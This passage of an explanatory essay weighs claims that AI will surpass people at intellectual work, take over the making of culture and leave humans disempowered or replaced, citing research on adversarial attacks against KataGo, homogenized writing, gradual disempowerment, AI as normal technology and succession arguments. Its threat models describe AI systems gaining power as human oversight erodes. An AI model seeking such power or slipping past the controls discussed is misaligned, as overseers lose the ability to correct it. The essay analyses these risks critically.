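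So far, mathematicians have kept working, as chess players did. About half of new mathematics papers disclose some use of AI, and the true share is probably higher. In October, before the Riemann proof, Avigad (2026) found in *The Future of Mathematics* that colleagues' reactions to AI were generally positive, though all of them expected their daily work to change. AI has also changed how mathematicians check each other's work. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. Torres reports that about eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

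### Weak spots in a superhuman program

Machines can have odd weaknesses even in a field they have mastered. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, mostly by luring it into surrounding a group of stones and then capturing the surrounding stones, a danger KataGo failed to detect. The attacking program was otherwise poor at Go, and human amateurs could beat it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help during play. KataGo was still far better than Pelrine at ordinary Go, but it was not superhuman in every position.

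### Is there one scale?

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, and a pocket calculator does arithmetic better than anyone, but neither is more intelligent than a person. Kelly expected AI systems to be many kinds of minds, each good at different things, because engineers who improve a design in one respect usually have to give up something in another.

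Two systems can be compared without a single scale, however. If one is better on every dimension, it is better overall no matter how the dimensions are weighted. Kelly's point about trade-offs is a reason to doubt that any one machine will be better than people on every dimension. But the ability claim is about machines in general, and people can use machines with different designs for different tasks, such as a chess program and a theorem prover.

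In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell uses experiments to support a similar objection. People who are good at one skill are often good at similar ones, which is why employers can learn something about a candidate from an exam. Mitchell argues that the same doesn't hold for AI. In one test, researchers at Apple added an irrelevant remark to simple word problems, such as that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average, and several models did much worse. Models can also do well on a benchmark because its questions were in their training data, or because of an accidental clue. One program for detecting skin cancer had learned that photographs of malignant growths often include a ruler.

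Mitchell's argument is strong against anyone who infers general ability from examination results, as Smith does in part. It is weaker against the results of 2026, because Claude could not have memorised a proof of the Riemann hypothesis when none existed. The kiwi problems come from tests of older models, though Mitchell writes that such failures have not gone away as the systems have progressed. Models that do better on one benchmark also usually do better on others, and Epoch's single index would be of little use if they didn't. But this correlation holds among AI models, so we can't use it to infer what a model can do from what a person with the same score could do.

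Williams (2026) raises the same doubt about the Riemann proof in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The ability needed for the proof may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and programming. If it doesn't, AI could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

The philosopher Shannon Vallor objects to the word "superhuman". In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (Vallor, 2024), she recalls asking the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how a system without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman "merely by being a faster problem-solver". In her view, people who use the word have reduced intelligence to producing outputs that someone can score or sell. They then find that a machine has more of it, and overlook everything their definition left out.

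Vallor is right that a mathematics score does not measure empathy, and that calling a machine "more than human" suggests it does. But the ability claim is about how well machines and people do intellectual work. Someone can agree with her whole essay and still expect machines to do that work better than people, just as a person can be worse at accounting than a program without being a lesser being.

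A machine also doesn't have to be better at everything to displace people. Until the middle of the twentieth century, "computer" was a job title for someone who did calculations for observatories, engineers and armies. The electronic machines that took over could not hold a conversation or recognise a face, but they were faster and more accurate at arithmetic, which was what employers were paying for. Machines overtook chess players just as decisively, but the players kept their audience because spectators want a contest between people. Whether a better machine displaces anyone therefore depends partly on whether the people who pay want the result or want a person to have produced it.

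### How much of the ability claim is true now?

The record supports a strong form of the ability claim for intellectual work that people can specify precisely, put into words or symbols, and check afterwards. The best AI systems do such work better than most people in most of the fields where anyone has compared the two, and in parts of mathematics they now compete with the world's best specialists. The record does not yet support the claim for most or all intellectual work. AI models did badly when METR asked them to design useful tests of AI, and they have been much weaker at operating a computer through its screen than at writing software. Nobody has measured how much of the world's intellectual work can be specified, expressed and checked in this way.

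Machines also get better at work they once did badly. Translating proofs into Lean was slow, expert work in March, and by September one researcher could leave most of it to a machine. Sceptics who expect people to keep the work that machines now do badly need a reason to think machines won't improve at it. One possible reason is that such work is hard to grade automatically, and developers have made the fastest progress where a computer can check the answer.

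## Will machines take over the making of culture?

The historian Yuval Noah Harari is the best-known defender of the culture claim, the prediction that humans will no longer make, select or pass on most culture. In *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization* (2023), he argues that almost all culture consists of language, and that human rights, gods and money exist because people told stories, wrote scriptures and passed laws. He reasons that once AI does these things better than the average person, it can begin to produce the culture people live in, and the "human-dominated part" of history may end.

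Harari went further at Davos in January 2026, saying in the World Economic Forum's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026) that "anything made of words will be taken over by AI", including law, books and religion. He thought religions based on books were especially exposed, because nobody can remember every word of every Jewish book but an AI easily can. He also predicted that most of the words in people's minds will soon come from machines.

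The argument assumes that whoever is best at producing an institution's words will take over the institution. Law is a counterexample, because a better tax code has no effect until a legislature passes it, no matter who drafts it. Harari could reply that legislators will start to pass laws that machines wrote and nobody read. They may, but that is a prediction about how legislators will behave, and AI's skill with language is not enough to support it.

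Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023) make a more careful case in *Machine culture*. They define culture as information that people acquire from others and that can affect their behaviour. Culture evolves through variation (new ideas and works appear), transmission (people pass them on) and selection (some spread and others fade). The printing press mainly changed transmission, but Brinkmann and colleagues argue that intelligent machines are changing all three processes at once.

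Brinkmann and colleagues use "machine culture" to mean any culture that machines generate or mediate, so a human song that a streaming service recommends already counts. Culture could become machine culture in this sense while people still wrote everything. They expect humans and machines to create things together, and they had GPT-4 draft their paper's conclusion. The claim that machines will take over the making of culture requires them to do most of the work in all three processes, and the evidence for each process differs a great deal.

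### Variation: better stories, but more alike?

In the best-known early experiment, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked 293 people to each write an eight-sentence story (*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, 2024). One group worked alone, another could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing who had been offered help.

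Stories by writers with one AI idea scored 5.4% higher for novelty than stories by people working alone, and stories by those with five scored 8.1% higher. Writers who had scored lowest on a word test of creativity beforehand gained most, while those who had scored highest gained almost nothing. But the stories in both AI groups were also more like each other, by 0.87 points with one idea and 0.72 with five on a 100-point scale of similarity in meaning. Scores in the unaided group spanned only 8.1 points, so the increases were 10.7% and 8.9% of that range. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains from using AI but readers as a whole get less variety.

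Later studies mostly had similar results. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 28 studies with 8,214 participants. AI alone was about as creative as people. People with AI help outscored people without it by 0.27 standard deviations, so the average assisted person did better than about 61% of the unassisted. Assisted people's ideas were less diverse by 0.86 standard deviations. This effect is much larger, but it comes from only six comparisons with 1,017 people, including Doshi and Hauser's experiment.

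When AI does all the writing, the loss of variety is greater. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev, in which essays by people added two to eight times as much to a collection's diversity as essays by GPT-4. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), Li, Hu and colleagues passed stories along a chain of six contributors who planned, wrote, reviewed and revised them. Readers rated the all-AI chains' stories 5.10 out of 7 for creativity, against 4.35 for the all-human chains' stories, but the AI stories scored 0.19 for diversity, against 0.53. For example, two separate AI chains produced stories in which a researcher treats a conscious AI as compensation for a lost daughter.

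All the AI contributors were copies of GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, so the experiment is a bit like comparing six stories by one author with six stories by different people. Li and colleagues also put one person into an otherwise automated chain. When that person wrote the plan, the stories became more varied and kept their high ratings. A person who revised the AI's drafts also added variety, but lowered the ratings.

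An earlier experiment, which shared two authors with this one, had the opposite result. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) placed 879 people and many copies of GPT-4o in networks where each participant chose a neighbour's story and elaborated on it. The human-only network was the least diverse on average, with a diversity score of 0.82, compared with 0.88 for the AI-only network. The mixed network started with low diversity but finished as the most diverse.

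The task probably explains much of the difference. Everyone in this experiment started from the same story, about a man called John who has lost his key. People kept John and the key, while GPT-4o dropped them and wrote about the cosmos. Li and colleagues gave people only a prompt, so they had to invent their own plots. Shiiku and colleagues also measured diversity by the words in the stories, while Li and colleagues measured it by their meaning. The two results suggest that people vary more when they invent and less when they build on each other's work, and most culture involves both.

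Researchers disagree about how to measure similarity. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) argues that the usual measure of similarity in meaning responds first to the length of the texts. Li and colleagues found no relation between length and diversity in their stories, so length probably doesn't explain their result, though it may explain other studies' results.

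The effect is also hard to find outside experiments. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) examined 44 years of papers from a leading conference on human-computer interaction and measured the share of four-word phrases that appeared in more than one paper. That share averaged 0.39% from 2009 to 2020, reached 0.45% in 2025 and fell back to 0.39% in 2026. The rise began in 2021, before the tools existed, and ended when their use should have been most widespread.

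In the natural sciences, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) finds that researchers who use AI publish about three times as many papers and receive nearly five times as many citations, while science as a whole concentrates on fewer topics. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) finds that papers using AI are more novel than others. Both findings can be true, as with the short stories. But neither study randomly assigned anyone to use AI, so the results may partly reflect ambitious scientists adopting new tools sooner.

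This evidence doesn't show that machines have taken over variation. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, people decided what to do with the AI's ideas. Still, 88% of those who could ask the AI for an idea did so, and their stories were about 5% closer to its suggestions than stories by people working alone. Many people evidently accept a machine's starting point when they lose nothing by doing so.

### Transmission: how much text do machines write?

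Researchers detect machine-written text in two main ways. One is to use a classifier, a program trained on human and machine writing that judges one text at a time. The other is to look for sudden changes in vocabulary across a large collection of texts. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues (2025) used past trends to predict how often each word should appear in biomedical abstracts in 2024, then measured how much more often it did. "Delves" appeared more than 25 times as often as predicted. This method can't identify which abstracts involved AI, but it gives a minimum estimate of the share that did, since some people use AI without leaving such words in the text.

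Weixin Liang and colleagues (2025) made similar estimates for several kinds of official and commercial writing. Jenna Russell and colleagues (2025) ran a classifier on 186,000 articles from American newspapers, and two marketing companies, Graphite and Ahrefs, did the same for web pages.

| Collection | Period | Estimated share | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical abstracts | 2024 | At least 13.5% processed with AI | Kobak and colleagues |
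| Corporate press releases | Late 2024 | Up to 24% of text | Liang and colleagues |
| United Nations press releases | Late 2024 | Nearly 14% of text | Liang and colleagues |
| American newspaper articles | Summer 2025 | About 9% partly or wholly AI-generated | Russell and colleagues |
| New English-language web articles | Early 2025 | About half mainly AI-generated | Graphite |
| New web pages | April 2025 | 74% contain some AI text | Ahrefs |

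The last two figures differ mainly because they count different things. Ahrefs counted a page if it contained any machine-written text, and classified only 2.5% of pages as entirely machine-written. So the claim that "most of the web is AI-generated" could be true or false, depending on whether it includes pages that a person wrote and then used a chatbot to revise in part.

A classifier's errors matter most where machine text is rare. Graphite's classifier wrongly flagged 4.2% of human articles and missed 0.6% of machine ones. If it flags half of a collection, the true share of machine text is about 48%, but if it flags 9%, the true share is about 5%. Error rates also vary between groups of writers. In 2023 Liang and colleagues found that seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61% of English essays by non-native speakers. Detectors have improved since then. *How LLMs Distort Our Written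 Language* (2026) cites an estimate by Pangram, which sells a detector, that AI wrote 21% of the reviews for a major machine-learning conference.

The vocabulary method has a different weakness, because people may pick up AI-associated words and use them in their own writing. There is some evidence that they do so in speech. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues, including Brinkmann, examined more than 360,000 academic talks and 770,000 podcast episodes, and found that words ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became abruptly more common after its release. Some speakers may have been reading from scripts written with ChatGPT's help, so Bryce Anderson and colleagues (2025) studied unscripted podcasts about science and technology. AI-associated words became more common there too, while their synonyms showed no consistent change.

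Harari's prediction about the words in people's minds would require far more than this. "Delve" is an old English word, and saying it more often may not give someone any new ideas. *Technohybridism* (2026) treats machine-written language as one more influence on ordinary language change and holds that people and institutions still decide which usages become normal.

Laboratory experiments test whether people also pass on machines' ideas. *Human–Machine Cultural Evolution*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes a 2022 study in which people copied an AI's unintuitive but better solution to a problem, but the people who learned from them didn't keep it. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) reports a later experiment with 30 small populations, each with five generations of eight members. Half of the populations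 had three machines in the first generation and only people after that. Machine strategies lasted if people rarely found them unaided but could easily learn and teach them. So a machine can make a lasting change to a human tradition, as it did in professional Go, even if only people pass the change on afterwards.

### Selection: who decides what spreads?

Machines already do a lot of selecting. Netflix engineers reported in 2015 that recommendations influenced about 80% of the hours people streamed. Ashton Anderson and colleagues (2020) found that Spotify users listened to a narrower range of music when they followed recommendations, and that those who broadened their tastes did so by relying less on recommendations. Brinkmann and colleagues add that Twitter's "who to follow" feature brought most new followers to people who were already popular.

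These figures don't show how much would change without the algorithm. People who watch a recommended film might have found it anyway, and the algorithm chose it because of what they had watched before. Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) tested this on YouTube with programs that first copied real users' viewing and then followed only the recommendations. For heavy viewers of partisan videos, following the recommendations led to less partisan videos than the users went on to choose themselves. Brinkmann and colleagues regard separating the algorithm's influence from people's own choices as an unsolved problem.

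People also choose between human and machine work, and the label affects their judgment. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024) showed 1,634 people poems by famous poets and imitations by GPT-3.5. The participants correctly identified whether a poem was by a human or an AI 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In a second experiment, 696 people rated the AI's poems more highly overall, but gave poems lower ratings when told that an AI had written them. Readers who weren't experts may have favored the AI's poems because they were simpler and more accessible. In a study by Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), trained writers strongly preferred human imitations of award-winning authors to those by ordinary chatbots, but preferred the AI's imitations once it had been trained on the author's complete works.

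A preference for human work protects human artists only if the audience knows which work is human. Russell and colleagues checked 100 of the newspaper articles their classifier had flagged and found that only five disclosed using AI.

The host at Davos told Harari that people still watch the Olympics even though cars are faster than runners, and might value human authors for the same reason. Harari answered that a client choosing between a financial adviser with a moving life story and an AI with better advice would follow the AI. Both comparisons are sound, but which one applies depends on what the audience wants, as it did with chess players and human computers. Human authorship matters more for a memoir, because readers want the events to have happened to someone, than for a dishwasher manual, which they read to get the machine working.

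So far, machines' share of new work is much larger than their share of people's attention. In November 2025 the music service Deezer said it received 50,000 fully AI-generated songs a day, 34% of all new uploads, yet these songs accounted for about 0.5% of listening. Graphite found that people had written 86% of the articles ranking in Google's search results, although machines were writing about half of new articles. Most works by people also find hardly any audience, so uploads are a poor measure of a culture. The share of reading, watching and listening time that people spend on machine-made work would be a better test of the claim that machines will take over the making of culture.

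### The rival account: a technology like print

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) think Harari is wrong to picture AI as an agent. They compare large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use what other people know. A price summarises the circumstances of many buyers and sellers, and a language model does something similar for a vast collection of human writing. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is indirectly consulting thousands of earlier applicants. On this account, people remain the makers of culture because only they investigate the world, revise their beliefs in response and invent new goals.

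One objection to this, from Harari's 2023 essay, is that AI can create ideas, whereas the printing press and radio only spread human ones. The comparison with markets answers this well, because a market also produces a price that no participant set, and nobody considers the market an author. So producing something new doesn't by itself show that a machine is more than a technology.

The account is weaker where it describes what models can do. Farrell and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that large models "simply sample and generate text and images" and have no conception of truth. Developers now also train models by rewarding answers that pass a computer's check. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge's work with Claude produced a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which no existing text contained. *AI as Social Technology*, a later version of the argument from the Knight First Amendment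 Institute, concedes that its focus on language models downplays scientific uses such as predicting how proteins fold.

The two accounts overlap more than the dispute between them suggests. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) combines them and describes AI as an alien system for coordination that runs through human social life. The experiments on similarity also cannot show which account is right. Farrell and colleagues expect models to be most accurate about what is common in their training data, which could make culture more uniform, but they think models with different perspectives could also make it more varied. Brinkmann and colleagues also allow for both uniformity and fragmentation.

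### An observation that would separate them

The accounts lead to different predictions about machines that stop receiving new material from people. If models reorganise human knowledge, their works should then become repetitive. If machines can make culture in their own right, they should be able to build on each other's works, select the better ones and keep producing worthwhile new ones without a human audience.

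Some evidence favours the first expectation. Brinkmann and colleagues discuss "model collapse", in which models trained repeatedly on machine-written text lose variety, but they suspect that machines could learn to preserve variety without people. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that models avoid collapse if developers add machine text to the original human text rather than replace the human text with it. This doesn't settle whether machines could preserve variety without people, because the models still train on the human text.

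*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) gives a small example on the other side. AI agents played a game in which each could give up resources to benefit another, and later generations learned from the strategies of successful agents. The population had variation, transmission and selection without human players. But the researchers designed the game and decided what counted as success, and the agents' ideas about cooperation came from models trained on human writing.

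Apparent cases of machines making culture outside the laboratory need careful checking. Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, soon had agents posting scriptures for a religion about lobsters. The security company Wiz then reported that about 17,000 people were behind the forum's 1.5 million registered agents, and that people could post while posing as agents. A lack of human listeners doesn't show that machines are making culture either, because programs can play machine-made songs without making anything from them. Deezer estimated that up to 70% of the plays of AI-generated songs were fraudulent, mostly from programs playing them to collect royalties.

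The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Claude agents wrote in September comes closer, because it includes thousands of intermediate theorems that the agents proved for each other's use, most of which people will never read. But people chose the theorem and supplied the main ideas, and the agents stopped once they had proved it. The evidence that machines can make culture would be stronger if a group of agents went on to choose its own next problems, and later agents kept using the results for years without anyone asking them to.

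## Does being less intelligent mean losing power or being replaced?

Machines could do most intellectual work, and even produce most culture, while people still decided what the machines were for. The best-known argument that people would lose this authority too compares them with gorillas, and Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, calls it the gorilla problem. In a passage quoted in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, he writes that humans control other species because of their intelligence, so making something smarter than yourself could be a bad idea. He adds that about ten million years ago, the ancestors of gorillas accidentally started the line that led to humans. Gorillas are far stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people do.

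Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Humans decide what happens to gorillas.
2. They can do so because they are more intelligent.
3. Machines will be more intelligent than humans.
4. Machines will therefore be able to decide what happens to humans.

### What made humans powerful?

The argument leaves out how intelligence produced human power. Human brains reached roughly their present size some 300,000 years ago, and for almost all of the time since, gorillas had little to fear from people. People hunted them with guns and cleared their forests for farms and timber mostly within the last few centuries. No one could have invented guns, farming and logging alone, and a person without them could not control a gorilla.

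Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half and 106 chimpanzees. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on tasks involving space, quantities and causes, but much better on social tasks such as learning from a demonstration. Adults would do better than chimpanzees on all of these tasks, but adults have had years of learning from other people.

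So a better version of the analogy is that animals that learn from each other and cooperate in large numbers can dominate animals that don't. Machines may do well by this standard too, because every copy of an AI model starts with everything the original learned, while no human child starts with everything its parents learned. But people also needed land, metal and labor to make guns and logging roads. An AI system has only the resources that people give it, or that it can get from them by trade, persuasion or theft.

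Gorillas also had no influence over what humans would be like, whereas people choose how to train an AI model, test it before release and decide what to connect it to. Vinge's argument about competition is a reason to doubt that people will use these advantages well.

Some huge shifts of power in human history did not result from differences in intelligence. The Spaniards who overthrew the Aztec Empire in 1521 had steel, horses and many thousands of local allies, and they unintentionally brought smallpox. Most countries today are not governed by their most intelligent people. Defenders of the analogy can answer that people differ too little in intelligence for these cases to count, and that even the most intelligent person needs other people's cooperation. This answer is reasonable, but it means that power depends on who needs whose cooperation as well as on intelligence.

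### Losing power without an enemy

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how humans could lose power without a sudden leap in AI ability or a hostile machine. They argue that the economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting or boycotting a company, and none of them can work without human labour and thought. The importance of this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

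In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and for over a century about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour. Businesses supply what people want because people have money, and most people have money because someone needs their work. If AI does the work, that money no longer goes to workers. Governments also need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and they need willing police to crush a protest. Harmful ideologies have needed people too, so one that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, but machines could keep spreading it whatever happened to its human believers.

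Kulveit and colleagues expect firms, states and individuals to hand work over to AI because those who insist on human oversight will fall behind. They also expect each loss of human influence to make the next one harder to resist. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could buy food, but they would depend on a state that no longer needed their work or taxes.

Disempowerment could be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people may stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy. If output grew twentyfold and people's share fell from nearly all of it to a tenth, they would have about twice as much as before but little say in what the economy produced. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs.

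*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reduces the scenario to a chain in which capable AI spreads, people lose their jobs and they can no longer afford to live. This version is simpler but weaker, because a basic income would prevent the last step, whereas in the original scenario a basic income is part of the problem.

### Testing the scenario

The main evidence that governments serve people because they need them comes from rentier states, which get their income from sources such as oil instead of taxes. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as examples of states that can ignore their citizens, but the evidence is mixed. Norway has enormous oil revenue and is still a democracy, probably because it was one before it found oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over many decades and found that increasing reliance on oil and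 minerals did not generally make them less democratic.

Being needed gives people power only if they can refuse to cooperate, by striking, emigrating or rebelling. Slave economies depended on the people they treated worst. In Qatar, foreign workers do most of the work but cannot vote, while the state gives generous benefits to citizens whose labour the economy needs much less. AI would therefore reduce the bargaining power of workers who can refuse now much more than that of workers who already can't.

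The need for people also may not shrink as much as the scenario requires. Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, argue that automating all labour is only one direction AI could take, and that researchers could work more on making teams of people more capable. They blame the present bias towards automation partly on economic incentives and partly on the culture of computer science. But competing firms will keep people working with machines only while the combination does better than machines alone, and in chess that advantage lasted between ten and twenty years.

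Wages won't be an early sign of who is right. In a model that Kulveit and colleagues use as an illustration, wages rise while AI takes over some tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. Rising wages therefore fit both the scenario and its opposite. Labour's share of income is a better indicator, but a fall in it would not necessarily be due to AI. In the United States, the share fell by several percentage points in the decade after 2000, long before AI could do much office work.

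Even if most people lost their economic importance, machines would not automatically gain what people had lost. Companies have shareholders, and software cannot legally own anything. The people who own the AI systems would most likely gain the most, at least at first. That could be a disaster for democracy, but it would not make the power claim true, because humans would still decide what happens, though far fewer of them. The owners would lose power too if they delegated so much that they could no longer follow or reverse the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen because AI labour will be too fast, large and complex for people to oversee. This part of the scenario has the least evidence, since no company has yet tried to run without human managers on a scale that would test it.

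In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the scenario includes only feedback that makes things worse, and has society slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In reality, people form movements and act on what they expect. If depositors expect a sound bank to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Jedlička thinks the expectation of superintelligent machines could cause upheavals before any exist, and calls this a "social singularity".

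Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might fail to stop the process because companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. They cite the tobacco industry's decades-long campaign as a precedent. But that example supports Jedlička at least as much. The share of American adults who smoked fell from about 42% in 1965 to under 12% in 2022 because governments, courts and the public eventually turned against a rich industry. Still, this took more than half a century, and the tobacco industry had not put the voters and jurors involved out of work, as AI would in the scenario. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect a more turbulent path than the scenario describes, but that path could also end with people losing power.

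*Gradual Disempowerment* states its premises better than most such arguments do, and it proposes measures, such as the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. But it doesn't predict what level any of these measures will reach or when, so for now it would be hard to refute.

### AI as a normal technology

The most influential case against these fears is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool which people can and should keep under control, and that it will transform the economy and society over decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

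*AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes a system's capability, what it can do, from its power, how far it can change the world. According to a summary of the paper, it argues that human power comes from using tools and not from raw intelligence. AI is one of those tools, so better AI can make people more capable as well. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says the writer Scott Alexander misread the paper on this point. Alexander had argued that evolution on the African savanna was unlikely to have given humans the best possible forecasting ability. The paper was comparing AI with trained teams that use polls and computers, and it predicts that AI will not be meaningfully better than such teams at forecasting events like elections.

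If capability and power are different, people can limit a machine's power without limiting its capability. They can give it only the permissions its task requires, monitor and audit it, and install circuit breakers that stop it when something goes wrong. These methods don't depend on the machine having good goals.

The distinction between capability and power is sound, and it supplies what the gorilla analogy is missing, but the two are not independent. A company that gives an AI agent only the permissions it needs will give it more as it becomes able to do more tasks. The agent then gains power through a series of decisions that may each be sensible.

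The argument that this will be slow divides technological change into invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from the law journal Jotwell, building a better language model is invention, turning it into a research tool for lawyers is innovation, and getting many law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to take longest. Thomas Edison opened his first American power station for the public in 1882, but electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and only about half twenty years later. Adoption was slow because owners had to redesign their factories to benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor found a small modern parallel in ChatGPT, where hardly anyone was using OpenAI's "thinking" models nearly a year after their release. Use rose sharply only when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically.

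Slow adoption is compatible with *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, which predicts a slow process. The disagreement is about oversight. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI, while Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that pay for such work to lose to firms that don't. Self-driving cars provide a little evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view. In 2023 a car operated by Cruise dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. The company lost its permit to run driverless cars in California, and its owner, General Motors, later stopped funding the robotaxi business, while its rival Waymo expanded. Careful control can be a commercial advantage when failures are visible and someone is liable for them. But a gradual loss of human influence causes no accident and leaves no obvious victim who could sue.

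Critics of the essay mostly dispute its assumptions about ability. *AI is Not Normal Technology* notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's division of labour between people and machines does not apply to superintelligent AI. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that concept incoherent as people usually describe it. For readers who think it makes sense, the essay leaves out the case that worries them most.

The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, reduces the dispute to whether AI can do everything people do, but better. If it can, theahura considers it "almost tautological" that no jobs will be left. That doesn't follow, because an employer may hire a worse worker when the better one is busy. People could therefore still find work if computing power were scarce enough, though perhaps at wages too low to live on. Jobs are also not the same as power, since retired voters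 and shareholders have influence without working. But theahura is right to ask sceptics to explain why AI could not learn a given task, when developers can record people doing it and train a model on the recordings.

### How the argument changed by November 2026

In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that their framework would survive even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits on its power lie outside the system. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks, and a model would not modernise it by improving its own design. By July 2026, Narayanan was defending a narrower claim. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), he said the framework was correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurred, for example through self-improvement. He still thought that no laboratory milestone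 would suddenly put everyone out of work.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly. The first question on their new research organisation's agenda is how to measure progress towards self-improvement. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

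The essay's title refers to a chart that plots how seriously someone takes AI's potential to transform society against how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow it down. Kapoor and colleagues think too few people take both seriously. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. Technological determinists ignore the trials, while defenders of the status quo treat them as settling the matter. Kapoor and colleagues want to find out whether testing could be faster.

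This is sensible advice about medicine, but it complicates the argument that people will keep control. Some bottlenecks exist because a person has to examine a decision and can refuse it. Anyone removing bottlenecks has to decide which ones only waste time and which ones preserve human authority, and competition will create pressure to remove both.

### Why has so little changed?

In July 2026 Noah Smith raised the puzzle of why AI had changed the world so little despite becoming extremely capable. Narayanan and Kapoor would explain this by slow diffusion. Another possibility is that AI still lacks some abilities that most jobs require. If a job consists of ten tasks and a machine can do nine, the employer still needs a person, and the largest change comes when the machine learns the tenth.

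Comparing new companies with older ones could help to distinguish these explanations. If old habits and procedures are the main obstacle, companies organised around AI from the start should far outperform older rivals that use the same models. If the main obstacle is what the models can't do, the new companies should struggle with the same tasks as the older ones. The comparison would work poorly in heavily regulated fields, because the law slows both.

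Anthropic is a partial test of Narayanan and Kapoor's view that capability and effect can be far apart, since few organisations have more experience with AI or more reason to use it. Its engineers' code output has grown far more than the pace at which its models improve, which supports that view. The case gives less support to their timescale of decades, because METR estimates that the pace of improvement roughly doubled in much less time.

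The puzzle counts against inferring power directly from intelligence, as Smith did with the tiger. It is less of a problem for Kulveit and colleagues, who expect apparent prosperity to hide people's loss of influence. But we would also see little change if they were wrong, so the lack of change doesn't support their forecast either.

### From losing power to disappearing

As with Smith's rabbit, losing power need not mean being replaced. Mountain gorillas have increased from a few hundred in the 1980s to more than 1,000 because people protect them. Anyone who predicts that humans will be replaced has to explain why their more intelligent successors would get rid of them, or why humans would die out on their own.

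James Lovelock, the scientist who proposed that living things help to regulate the Earth's climate, expected electronic beings to succeed humans without exterminating them. In *Novacene* (2019), he predicted that these beings would design their own successors and think roughly 10,000 times faster than people, a gap he thought was similar to the one between people and plants. He expected them to preserve organic life because they too would need a cool planet. That would give them a reason to preserve forests and plankton, which help to cool the Earth, but they might also have a reason to restrain people, who have been heating it.

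Richard Sutton, who won a Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, has given a more explicit argument. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he reasoned in four steps that succession is inevitable:

1. No government or organisation represents all of humanity, and people don't agree on how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works.
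3. They will not stop at the human level, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will inevitably gain resources and power.

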